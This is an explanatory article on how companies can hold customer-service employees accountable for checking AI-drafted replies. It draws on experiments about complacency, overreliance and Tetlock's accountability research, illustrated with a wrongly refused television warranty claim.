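# How to hold employees accountable for AI tools in customer service

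## What does it mean to hold an employee accountable for an AI tool's work?

Many customer service employees now use generative AI to answer questions, process refunds and decide claims. This software learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text on request. It writes fluently even when it has the facts wrong, and companies usually expect the employee to catch its mistakes. Holding an employee accountable for the tool's work means creating an expectation that someone may ask them to explain and justify what they did with its output, and that their answer will have consequences.

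One of the six experiments on AI oversight in Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking* (2026) uses a case like the following. A customer makes a warranty claim for a television. The technician who examined the set found irregular power and noted, in one line of the diagnostic report, that the cause might be a defect in the set's own power unit. The warranty covers manufacturing defects. An AI tool drafts a letter refusing the claim on the ground that the customer's home power supply caused the problem. An employee approves the letter and it goes out.

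### Three ways AI enters service work

In a live chat or call, a tool can suggest an answer while the customer waits. In *Generative AI at Work* (working paper 2023, journal article 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied such a tool at a software company. It ran on a GPT-3 model, several generations behind current ones, and suggested replies that support agents could send, edit or ignore. The company gave agents access at different times, mostly in 2020 and 2021, so the economists could compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not have it yet.

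Across 5,172 agents, access to the AI tool raised the number of customer issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most. The working paper put their improvement at 34%, and agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. That decline suggests that good employees may sometimes accept a suggestion worse than what they would have written themselves. The economists measured speed, resolution rates and customer satisfaction, but they did not count the wrong suggestions that agents passed on.

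For the warranty letter, the tool prepares a full AI draft rather than a suggestion, and nothing happens until the employee approves it. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar routine at a power company's call centre in China, based on interviews with 13 employees. The tool there transcribes each call as it happens and fills in the form that records the customer's request. One team leader explained that trimming the tool's wordy template could take longer than typing a sentence or two from scratch. Employees also check the address field by hand because the system uses the address to pick the power supply unit, which affects where the job goes next. Without manual checks, the team leader said, "there will be many errors."

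These employees had good reason to check their tool, because it made frequent, obvious mistakes. It split up phone numbers, struggled with Cantonese and mistook a loud voice for a bad attitude. Qin and colleagues did not analyse any logs of the work, so it is unclear whether the employees checked as much as they told the interviewers.

A tool can also act alone while an employee supervises. It would then refuse the warranty claim and send the letter itself, and the employee would see only the cases it passed on or a sample of finished ones. *Artificial intelligence and work design*, by Jooss, Solnet and colleagues, counts this growing capacity to act without human intervention among the traits that set AI apart from earlier office software. Another is that most users cannot follow how an AI system arrives at its output. An employee who supervises such a system can describe how they watched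 it and when they stepped in, but can rarely explain why it refused a particular claim.

General figures on AI adoption give little idea of how common each of these uses is in service work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week, with large differences between regions. That figure covers users of every kind, so it doesn't distinguish employees who receive suggestions from those who approve drafts, and it may miss employees whose claims software has a built-in model. A survey would have to ask who sends the reply and who can stop it. Even then, the Chinese call centre would fall into two categories, because its employees use live transcripts and prefilled forms in the same call.

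For accountability, the three uses differ mainly in how much chance the employee has to check the tool's work. An employee with a customer on the line has seconds to judge a suggestion. An employee with a draft can, in principle, open the diagnostic report before sending the letter. A supervisor of an autonomous tool often learns of a mistake only after the customer has received it.

### What accountability adds to responsibility

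Le and Kunz take their definition of accountability from Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of the psychological research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. Accountability is the explicit or implicit expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. It usually includes the expectation that a poor justification will have negative consequences. The employee who approved the warranty letter is accountable in this sense if they thought, at the time, that somebody might ask why they refused the claim when the technician had pointed to the power unit.

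An employee can be accountable for work that nobody ends up evaluating. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability in organisations, stresses that the possibility of an evaluation is enough. The person must also believe that they may have to explain themselves, that rewards or sanctions depend on the evaluation, and that there is an audience whose judgement counts. A monthly quality score that the employee has no chance to discuss meets only part of this description.

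A company cannot create accountability by announcing it. Hall and colleagues argue that the employee's own reading of the situation, which they call felt accountability, is what changes behaviour. The company's rules are imposed accountability, and the two can differ a good deal. In one of Le and Kunz's experiments, participants who had to justify their checks to a manager rated their own accountability at 6.07 on average, against 5.63 for participants who did not have to. In another experiment, with much the same instruction, the averages were 6.32 and 3.56. Since similar instructions had such different effects on paid participants reading a short scenario, a manager should not assume that a line in the staff handbook will make employees feel accountable.

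Of the ideas that get confused with accountability, responsibility is the closest. An employee who handles warranty claims is responsible for deciding them properly, and by approving the letter they also help cause a wrong refusal. Both are true even if no one else takes an interest. Hall and colleagues report that researchers commonly distinguish accountability from responsibility by its outside audience, because a person can feel responsible alone but is accountable to someone. A conscientious employee may study every diagnostic report even though no one will ever ask about it, but a company that depends on this has responsible staff without any arrangement for holding them accountable.

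Legal liability concerns who must compensate a customer or pay a penalty. Courts and regulators decide this under rules the employer does not write, and liability can differ from accountability inside the firm. The retailer may owe the customer a repair even though the employee can give a good account of how they checked the letter. Sometimes the penalty falls on the individual. Le and Kunz mention two lawyers who had to pay fines after submitting court citations that an AI tool had made up.

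Surveillance alone does not require an employee to explain anything. Claims software can record whether the employee opened the diagnostic report and how long it stayed on the screen. A reviewer might use that log as evidence, but the employee has not yet explained anything and may never get the chance. Le and Kunz use the term "monitoring accountability" for the duty to justify one's checks. The term can be confusing because "monitoring" here means the employee checking the AI tool, not the company watching the employee. Le and Kunz blur this distinction when they advise managers that people who know the company monitors their AI use will check more critically. In their experiments, they asked participants to justify their decisions to a manager, but they did not separately test the effect of being watched with no duty to explain.

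### Five choices in any arrangement

Every accountability arrangement determines who answers, to whom, for what, when, and with what consequence, even if nobody has thought about these terms. Two companies could both announce that their staff "answer for AI-assisted decisions" and mean different things, such as the following.

| Choice | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The employee who approved the letter | The whole claims team |
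| To whom? | An experienced colleague in claims | The head of the department |
| For what? | How they checked the draft against the diagnostic report | The number of complaints about refused claims |
| When? | Before the letter goes out | At the end of the quarter |
| With what consequence? | The letter comes back for correction | A smaller team bonus |

An employee at Company A has a clear reason to open the diagnostic report. An employee at Company B has little reason to, because the complaint may never come, a colleague may have handled the case, and the bonus depends on hundreds of other letters. This comparison is an illustration, not a finding, and Company A's arrangement costs more because a second person has to spend time on each letter. But the details of the arrangement clearly matter a lot. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-wrote the 1999 review, told Beck (2017) in an interview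 that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only quite specialised ones make people more self-critical.

What the employee answers for needs the most careful wording. Monitoring accountability means having to justify how one checked an AI tool's output before using it. Performance accountability means having to answer for one's work as a whole, whether or not AI was involved. An employee may have an excellent record on warranty claims and meet every performance target without ever having had to explain how they check the AI tool's drafts.

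Performance accountability has two further types. In outcome accountability, the evaluator judges results, such as whether the refusal was correct or the customer was satisfied. In process accountability, the evaluator judges how the employee did the work. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes balancing the two as a recurring dilemma for managers in both private companies and public bodies.

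"Process" is also ambiguous. It may mean following a procedure, such as opening the claim, confirming the purchase date, attaching the diagnostic report and ticking the box for each step. Or it may mean justifying one's reasoning, such as explaining why the evidence in the report supports a refusal. An employee who never read the line about the power unit could complete every step of the procedure, but would have trouble justifying the refusal to someone who had read the report.

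Timing also matters, both when employees learn that they may have to answer for a decision and when they actually do. Hall and colleagues emphasize the first, particularly whether people know before they decide. Suppose a company reviews an audit sample, a share of finished cases, every Friday. Employees who know about the review can take it into account on Tuesday, when the letter is on the screen. If they first hear of it after a complaint, they can only defend a letter that the customer has already read. A late review can therefore still shape the decision if employees are warned early, but it cannot stop the letter from being sent.

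Hall and colleagues count rewards as consequences, as well as punishments. Much milder things may also count, such as a respected colleague's low opinion or an hour spent putting the case right.

### Naming the errors

When the employee approves the flawed warranty letter, they make a false acceptance, which means approving AI output that contains an error. Le and Kunz call this a false confirmation. The opposite mistake is a false rejection, in which the employee rejects or rewrites a correct draft. False rejections attract less attention because the customer may never notice them, but they use up the time the tool should have saved, and a needless rewrite can introduce a new mistake. An arrangement that frightened employees into redoing every draft would bring false acceptances close to zero, but the tool would no longer save time.

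Research on automation, much of it from aviation, also distinguishes commission errors, in which a person acts on an automated aid's wrong output, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Although the warranty letter left something out, the employee made a commission error by acting on what the tool produced. An omission error would occur if the tool flagged doubtful claims and let the rest through, but failed to flag this one, and the employee, who looks only at flagged claims, never saw it. Requiring employees to explain each draft they approve covers commission errors, but not claims that no employee saw.

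These terms all describe results, whereas AI complacency describes conduct, namely neglecting to check AI output that may contain errors. An employee can skip the checks all week without making an error if every draft happens to be right, and a careful employee can still miss the line about the power unit. A count of errors is therefore a poor measure of complacency, and it becomes less reliable as the tool improves.

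### Complacency and overreliance

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research on pilots and other operators of automated systems, attributes complacency to how people divide their limited attention rather than to a defect of character. When an automated system handles one of their tasks, people shift attention from that task to the ones that nobody else is doing. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it.

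The employee with the warranty letter is in much the same position. They have a queue of customers, a half-written reply to somebody else and a draft that looks finished. The other tasks will visibly fail if the employee ignores them, whereas the draft will usually turn out fine. It is sensible to shift some attention to the other tasks, but it is not obvious how much. An employee who receives 60 drafts in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each. If reading the diagnostic report properly takes ten, they cannot check everything, and it would be unfair to call the unread reports neglect.

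Le and Kunz build on this account, but they define complacency as a tendency to neglect validation "intentionally", and later as a "conscious (or semi-conscious)" decision. A manager looking at an approved letter can't tell whether any neglect was intentional, so the plainer definition, which doesn't require intention, is easier to apply.

Le and Kunz also separate complacency from overreliance, which means deferring to AI in the belief that its judgment is better. The difference is clear in principle. A complacent employee doesn't look at the diagnostic report, while an overreliant one sees the line about the power unit and concludes that the tool was right to discount it. Le and Kunz attribute complacency to where people put their attention and overreliance to misplaced trust.

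Le and Kunz designed an experiment to separate complacency from overreliance, and its results partly support the distinction. Participants who felt less accountable for checking scored higher on complacency but not measurably higher on overreliance. Le and Kunz also compared the two routes by which low accountability might lead people to accept a wrong draft, one through complacency and one through overreliance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.21. Because this interval just includes zero, the experiment does not firmly establish that the route through complacency is stronger.

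In each of the three experiments that followed, overreliance predicted complacency. With other measured factors held constant, one extra point on the overreliance scale went with 0.29, 0.32 and 0.18 extra points of complacency respectively. These moderate associations are consistent enough to take seriously, though too small for the two scales to be measuring the same thing. They don't show whether overreliance or complacency comes first, because Le and Kunz did not vary overreliance themselves.

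Trust in an AI tool could lead an employee to neglect checking its work. Someone who believes that the tool is better at warranty claims than they are has a good reason to spend their attention elsewhere. Le and Kunz acknowledge that people who see an AI system as highly capable may reduce their oversight of it. Parasuraman and Manzey had already gone further. They treated complacency and automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid's advice instead of looking at the evidence, as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

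So a company can seldom sort its employees into the complacent and the overreliant, but it can often find out what happened in a given case. The log shows whether the employee opened the diagnostic report. If they did, someone has to ask what they made of the line about the power unit, because the log doesn't show whether they read the line and deferred to the tool or missed it. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Requiring employees to justify their checks gives someone who never opened the report a reason to open it. An employee who read the line and trusted the tool anyway may need something else first, such as examples of the tool getting this kind of claim wrong.

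## Does accountability for checking reduce the AI errors that employees let through?

Accountability for checking probably reduces these errors when employees feel accountable, but the size of the reduction is still unclear, and announcing accountability without doing more sometimes changes nothing. The most direct evidence comes from Le and Kunz, who ran six experiments with a total of 1,370 participants. In each experiment, participants read a short workplace scenario, learned how strictly they would have to answer for checking an AI tool's output, and decided whether to use that output. Studies 1A, 1B and 2 test the basic claim that people who feel little accountability become complacent, and that complacent people approve wrong drafts. The other three experiments add complications such as a heavy workload or a task shared with colleagues.

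### Three tests with faulty drafts

In Study 1A, 200 people recruited online played employees of a marketing agency. Their client, a clothing shop, wanted social media posts that mentioned its opening hours, its click-and-collect service and free shipping on orders over $50. An AI tool had drafted four posts, and participants accepted or rejected each one. Two posts were accurate. The third said the shop was open around the clock, although the client had given ordinary daytime hours. The fourth promised free shipping on every order.

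Le and Kunz split the participants into two groups. One read that they had to verify all the AI content thoroughly, submit it to their manager for review and justify their decisions before anything went to the client. The other read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that the posts could go out without the manager seeing them.

Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent. Each point lower on the seven-point accountability scale went with 0.30 more points of complacency. More complacent participants were more likely to accept the false posts. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the wrong opening hours by about 1.75 and the odds of accepting the false shipping offer by about 1.6. For the opening hours, that would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 64%.

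The best feature of this experiment is its two accurate posts, which help show whether complacent participants simply agreed to everything. If they had, they would have accepted the accurate posts more often too, but they did not measurably do so. The contrast with the accurate posts is clear for the wrong opening hours but weaker for the shipping offer, where the margins of error overlap with those for one of the accurate posts. Participants who felt more accountable were no more likely to reject the accurate posts, so there is no sign here that accountability led to false rejections.

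For Study 1B, Le and Kunz recruited 160 retail workers, more than a quarter of whom had over ten years' experience. They acted as customer service analysts for a clothing brand called Ecowear and reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback. The summary included a false claim that customers appreciated the colour options, which none of the reviews had mentioned. Low accountability was again associated with complacency, and complacent participants were more likely to accept the false summary. Experienced workers were no less complacent than newer ones.

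In Study 1B, retail workers who considered themselves readier to use AI were no more complacent than the others, but each extra point on the readiness scale roughly doubled their odds of accepting the false summary. Although Le and Kunz pass over this result, it means that some errors got through for reasons the complacency scale does not measure, and that a company cannot assume its keenest AI users are its best checkers.

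In Study 2, which compared complacency with overreliance, all 239 participants saw a promotional email that an AI tool had drafted for a car dealership's year-end sale. The email said an SUV offer was valid both online and in the showroom, when it was valid only online. A one-point drop in felt accountability was associated with 0.29 points more complacency and a negligible 0.05 points more overreliance.

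The table sets out the main figures. Its last row is a calculation from the group comparisons that Le and Kunz report.

| | Study 1A | Study 1B | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 online participants | 160 retail workers | 239 online participants |
| Average felt accountability under strict and lax instructions (out of 7) | 6.07 and 5.63 | 6.03 and 4.87 | 6.32 and 3.56 |
| Extra complacency for each point of lower accountability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
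| Change in the odds of accepting an error for each extra point of complacency | × 1.75 (hours), × 1.6 (shipping) | × 1.7 | × 1.4 |
| Share of the variation in felt accountability that the instructions explain | 4% | 20% | 46% |

### How much of this did accountability cause?

When researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups are alike on average, so a clear difference between them must come from the instructions. But Le and Kunz's main analyses compare participants by how accountable they said they felt, rather than by assigned group. A conscientious person may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever the instructions say, so felt accountability could predict careful checking without causing it.

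This problem is serious in Study 1A, where the instructions explain only about 4% of the variation in felt accountability. Participants with lax instructions already averaged 5.63 out of 7, so the strict instructions had little room to raise the figure. Study 2 is much more convincing because its instructions explain nearly half of the variation. If the reported link is causal, the strict instructions lowered complacency by about 0.8 points in Study 2, roughly half the typical spread between participants, and by 0.13 points in Study 1A.

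The evidence that complacency leads to errors is weaker. Le and Kunz measured complacency with a rating scale but did not vary it. A participant who skims every text may score high on complacency and also miss the wrong opening hours, and a stricter manager might not change how that person reads. They also describe accepting a false post without thorough verification as a marker of complacency, then use complacency to explain why people accept false posts. Logging whether participants went back to the client's information would have measured their checking separately from their errors.

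The article does not report how many false drafts each group accepted, which is what a manager would mainly want to know, but its equations for the retail workers allow a rough estimate. The equations split the link between accountability and acceptance into a part that runs through complacency and a remainder. Low accountability raised acceptance through complacency, but the remainder was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Using each group's average accountability rating, the equations predict an acceptance rate of about 54% for both groups.

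On this reconstruction, about half the retail workers approved the false summary, and the strict instructions made almost no difference to the total. The margin of error is wide, so the instructions might have prevented or caused several errors in every hundred drafts. Study 2 looks better because both parts of the link point in the same direction. Its lax instructions would, through complacency alone, raise a 50% chance of accepting the faulty email to about 57%. Avoiding that increase would be worthwhile in a contact centre that sends thousands of letters, but most of the errors would remain.

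Kunz and Le go further in a summary for practitioners, calling the absence of accountability for monitoring the "primary driver" of AI complacency. Their figures do not support the word "primary". Felt accountability, combined with prior AI experience in the analyses that included it, explained 7% of the variation in complacency in Study 1A, 6% in Study 1B and 15% in Study 2. In two of the three later experiments, a one-point increase in overreliance was associated with a larger rise in complacency than a one-point decrease in accountability was. Accountability seems to be one of several influences, and it is the one a manager can change most easily.

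### Which part of the instructions worked?

The strict instructions combined an order to verify thoroughly, a manager's review and a duty to justify decisions. The order takes one sentence in a handbook, whereas a manager who reviews every letter may spend as long on each one as the employee who approved it. Le and Kunz always varied the three together, so their results do not show whether the order alone would bring the same benefit.

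The manager's review might even have worked against the other two. An employee who knows someone else will read the warranty letter may read it less closely. If so, the duty to justify could be more effective than it appears in the results, because the review offset part of its benefit. An experiment could separate the two effects by requiring some participants to explain their checks without a review, and having a manager review the work of others who don't have to explain theirs.

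Another problem is that the lax instructions told participants they were responsible only for basic verification, so those who checked the posts lightly did what the employer had asked. Part of the difference between the groups may show only that people follow instructions about how thorough to be. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same instructions to verify the posts and tell only one group that they would have to explain how they did it.

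Le and Kunz acknowledge that online volunteers acting out a role in simplified tasks cannot fully reproduce the behaviour of professionals. But they point out that participants rated the scenarios as realistic, with averages above 5.5 out of 7 throughout, and that the results held among retail workers. They also call the design a "causally identified test" of how insufficient accountability drives complacency. That description would fit a direct comparison of the assigned groups better than it fits the regressions they report.

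The realism ratings suggest that participants found the stories believable, but the stakes were not real. No real customer would have gone to the dealership for an online-only offer, and no real manager was waiting for an explanation. Participants also handled at most four drafts, with the correct information supplied shortly beforehand, so Le and Kunz could not observe how people check drafts after weeks of approving similar letters. They call for experiments with partner companies and analyses of operational data, which would address both problems.

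### Older evidence from automation

Psychologists began studying this question long before generative AI, mostly with simulated aircraft. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives an idea of how often people follow a faulty aid when they don't have to account for doing so. She had 80 students monitor gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was usually right, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

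Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Skitka had told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always correct. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right when 94% were, so underestimating a tool evidently does not ensure that people check it.

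The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. A company that introduces AI drafts could likewise see better average results along with a new kind of error that employees working alone would rarely make.

Two later experiments tested whether accountability helps. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) discusses both in a review of research on accountability and automation. In the earlier one, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer omission and commission errors. This result supports the general idea behind Le and Kunz's work but not monitoring accountability in particular, because participants had to answer for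 how well they did and did not separately have to justify how they had checked the aid.

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. The sample was small and the aids were often wrong, so the benefit may not carry over to an AI tool that drafts nearly every letter correctly. The result suggests that accountability matters most when there are many errors to catch.

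### Being told and feeling it

In a simulator experiment in the late 1990s, holding some professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. The pilots were trained on "glass cockpits", where computer displays replace most of the dials. In the scenarios, they could miss problems that the automation had not reported or follow incorrect cues.

The researchers then looked at the pilots' own beliefs and found that those who felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had reported a similar link in a simulated cockpit, where participants who saw themselves as accountable relied less blindly on the automation. Both findings concern felt accountability. The pilot result deserves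 some caution because the researchers found it only when they went back to the data after their planned comparison had shown nothing.

Feeling accountable may make people check, in which case the researchers' instructions failed because they did not make pilots feel accountable. Or being careful may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to double-check, so making a careless pilot feel accountable might achieve little. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can Le and Kunz's regressions, which also rely on felt accountability.

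Pilots may also feel accountable already, since they work under licences, checklists and accident investigations. A researcher's instruction adds little to that. Study 1A may have had the same problem, because participants given the lax instructions already felt quite accountable. A company can check for this beforehand by asking employees whether they expect anyone to question a letter they have approved. If nearly all of them do, a new announcement about accountability is unlikely to change much. The pilots' result is less discouraging for a company where hardly any employees expect to be questioned.

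When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there. Employees who explain their decisions afterwards may make the same mistake. For example, an employee who didn't open the diagnostic report for the television may sincerely recall doing so because they usually do. A short note written at the time of approval, or a log of which documents the employee opened, gives the reviewer more reliable evidence than the employee's memory.

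Wilkins found a different mismatch between what people felt and what they did. He had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. He told half of them that he would interview them afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared, in their own scores and in their partner's scores, but not significantly in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions. With eleven measures and only 40 people, chance could account for some of the three differences. People can also be prepared to justify a decision without expecting to have to, so the rating may have missed the feeling that affected how they played.

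### Responsibility, warnings and stakes

A recruitment experiment gives the clearest warning against relying on an announcement. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to use an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening more detailed pages, and the software recorded every click.

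Participants received one of three instructions. A control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that they must check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. The third instruction resembles monitoring accountability, although nobody actually asked these participants to justify anything.

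The warning about errors increased checking, as measured by clicks, but the instruction about responsibility did not. Participants who had read about their responsibility nevertheless agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, with an average of 3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Le and Kunz's complacency scores deserve some caution because they are also ratings, which may not match what people did.

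In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants for both jobs, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.34. Checking therefore seems useful, but telling people about their responsibility did not get them to check more. With about 30 people per instruction, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. A legal paragraph may also do little to make people feel that a particular person will ask them about a particular decision.

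Warning employees about errors may not be an adequate substitute for holding them accountable. Skitka's students had also heard that their aid could fail, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The warning may have prevented some errors, since she did not include an aided group without it for comparison, but it was clearly not enough. The recruitment warning was more specific and told people to check all relevant information before deciding. For warranty letters, a company could reasonably combine a warning with accountability by telling employees that the tool sometimes overlooks a line in the diagnostic report, and that a colleague may ask how they dealt with that line.

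Researchers also disagree about how working with AI affects people's sense of responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues expected people to hand some of their responsibility over to the system, as they do when they share a task with co-workers. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when they work with an AI system than when they work with a colleague. In its first experiment, participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, then rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. These ratings record how people apportion responsibility, but they would not show whether someone had opened the loan file.

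Some experiments raise the stakes of a decision instead of asking people to justify it. Le and Kunz cite Haduong and Smith (2024) for the claim that high personal stakes make people scrutinise AI recommendations more closely and decide more accurately. They cite the paper under a title in which performance pressure "improves" AI-assisted decisions, but what appears to be the same paper now has the more cautious title *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). It examines pressure in combination with different ways of explaining the AI's advice, and it treats that advice as a second opinion, whereas an employee who opens a finished AI-written refusal letter sees the AI's opinion first.

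By contrast, *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants followed wrong AI recommendations more often when the stakes were raised. Its 52 participants made decisions first alone and then with AI support, 28 of them under raised stakes. The researchers expected higher stakes to improve performance, but performance did not improve, and the greater reliance on wrong recommendations was the only significant difference between the groups. The difference was modest and the sample small, so the study doesn't establish that pressure usually causes errors. But a threatened penalty for mistakes may lead an anxious employee to defer to the tool, whereas a question about the diagnostic report at least directs their attention to the evidence.

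### A trial still under way

Few experiments have randomly assigned accountability for an AI tool's errors. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) registered one, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. The registry lists it as ongoing until December 2027 and gives no results. According to the entry, the plan was fixed before data collection, but the entry dates from 30 March 2026 and lists the intervention as starting on 10 January 2026. The researchers may therefore have collected some data before they registered the plan.

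About 400 participants will forecast demand for products. One group will work without AI. The other four will receive AI forecasts and differ in how trustworthy the tool appears and who is responsible for its errors. Some participants will read that they are responsible, and others that a separate analytics team monitors and corrects the tool. This design separates trust from accountability, which Le and Kunz could only do statistically.

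The main outcome is the weight that participants give to the AI's advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast)

Suppose a participant first predicts sales of 100 units, the tool predicts 140, and the participant settles on 130. The weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A high weight is a mistake only when the advice is bad, so Dharanikota and Ilango will also measure how far each final forecast is from true demand. If accountable participants gave the tool less weight and forecast less accurately as a result, accountability would have caused the numerical equivalent of false rejections.

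A second experiment, also with about 400 participants, will divide accountability into liability (who takes the blame), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the tool's output). This may be the more useful of the two experiments for a company, because Le and Kunz's instructions combined several measures. But it will not test the effect of having to justify one's checks, and a forecast based on two numbers is much easier to question than a fluent refusal letter.

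## When does scrutiny make employees more careful, and when does it backfire?

Employees are most likely to think critically about an AI draft if they know, before approving it, that they will have to explain their decision to a well-informed person whose opinion they cannot guess. They tend to agree with that person's opinion if they can guess it, and to defend the draft if they have already sent it. This account comes mainly from Philip Tetlock, and it helps explain why telling employees they will be held accountable can change little or even make matters worse.

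### Three ways of coping

Tetlock's model assumes that people avoid mental effort where they can. The easiest way to satisfy someone is to adopt their opinion, which people can do only if they know it. Suppose a team leader often complains that customers blame manufacturers for their own bad wiring. An employee who answers to that leader can refuse the television claim without thinking hard about the technician's note.

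An employee who doesn't know what the team leader thinks can't take this shortcut. The best preparation is then to look for objections a critical reader might raise, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. The employee may ask why the technician mentioned the power unit at all, and so find the mistake.

Once the letter has gone out, admitting a mistake could make the employee look careless, so they are likely to put most of their effort into justifying the refusal. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering. It can extend to putting more resources into a failing policy. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) mention in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, decision makers were most likely to do this when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

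### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues tested all three predictions by asking 325 participants for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of them knew nothing about this person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

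The researchers also had some participants write down their thoughts on each issue before stating an opinion, while others stated an opinion first. Trained scorers rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and saw nothing more to discuss scored 1. One who thought some crimes deserved it but worried about executing innocent people scored 3. To score higher, participants had to connect such considerations to each other.

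| Whom participants expected to answer to | Complexity when they wrote before stating an opinion | Complexity when they wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants' thinking was most complex when they had not yet taken a position and had to answer to someone whose views they didn't know. Among those who had already taken a position, accountability made thinking simpler than it was in the anonymous group. Taking a position first made no real difference to anonymous participants, so the simpler thinking came from having taken a position and also expecting to defend it.

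All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions, but those who committed to an opinion before reflecting still thought defensively. A company that tells employees about its Friday reviews in advance may have the same problem. An employee may remember the review, press "approve" anyway, and think about the case only when the reviewer asks about it.

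Warning people early that they will have to justify a judgement still has some value. Lerusse (2024), in *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians*, describes an earlier experiment in which Tetlock varied when people got this warning. People warned before they saw the evidence did not give too much weight to whatever they read first, but people warned afterwards still did. An employee probably needs both the warning before opening the case and a moment to think about the case before approving the draft.

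Participants in a study by Tetlock and colleagues adopted a known audience's view only if they had written down their thoughts first. The researchers had expected this conformity to be almost automatic. Among those who had written down their thoughts, participants expecting a liberal partner averaged 5.49 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers meant more liberal opinions, compared with 4.80 in the anonymous group and 4.37 among those expecting a conservative. Participants who stated their opinions straight away hardly moved. People seem to have needed time to think their way into the other person's position. Giving employees more time to consider a draft could therefore backfire if they already know which decision their manager would like.

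The effects were also small in absolute terms. Even in the most thoughtful group, the average score was about 2, so many of these participants did not clearly recognise two sides of an issue. The experiment also could not test whether complex thinking was more accurate, because opinions about the death penalty have no agreed correct answer. Complex thinking is not necessarily more accurate. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites research in which accountability made people more easily distracted by weak evidence. An employee could write a thoughtful note about the age of the television and the customer's tone and still miss the line about the power unit.

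### What a useful reviewer is like

The research that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed in 1999 suggests that accountability improves judgement only under demanding conditions. People must learn that they are accountable before they make up their minds. They must not know what the audience thinks, and must believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told Beck that people should also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

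Ordinary workplaces unintentionally fail to meet most of these conditions. Managers make their preferences known as part of their job. Reviews usually happen after the decision, and the reviewer may be a department head who has never read a diagnostic report.

When a supervisor praises whoever sends the most letters per hour, or publishes a weekly ranking of how often each employee accepts the AI tool's drafts, employees who are asked how they checked a draft know that the supervisor wants a short answer and an approval. Having to explain their checks then gives them little reason to look for problems. If the supervisor is known to distrust AI, employees instead feel pressure to reject even correct drafts.

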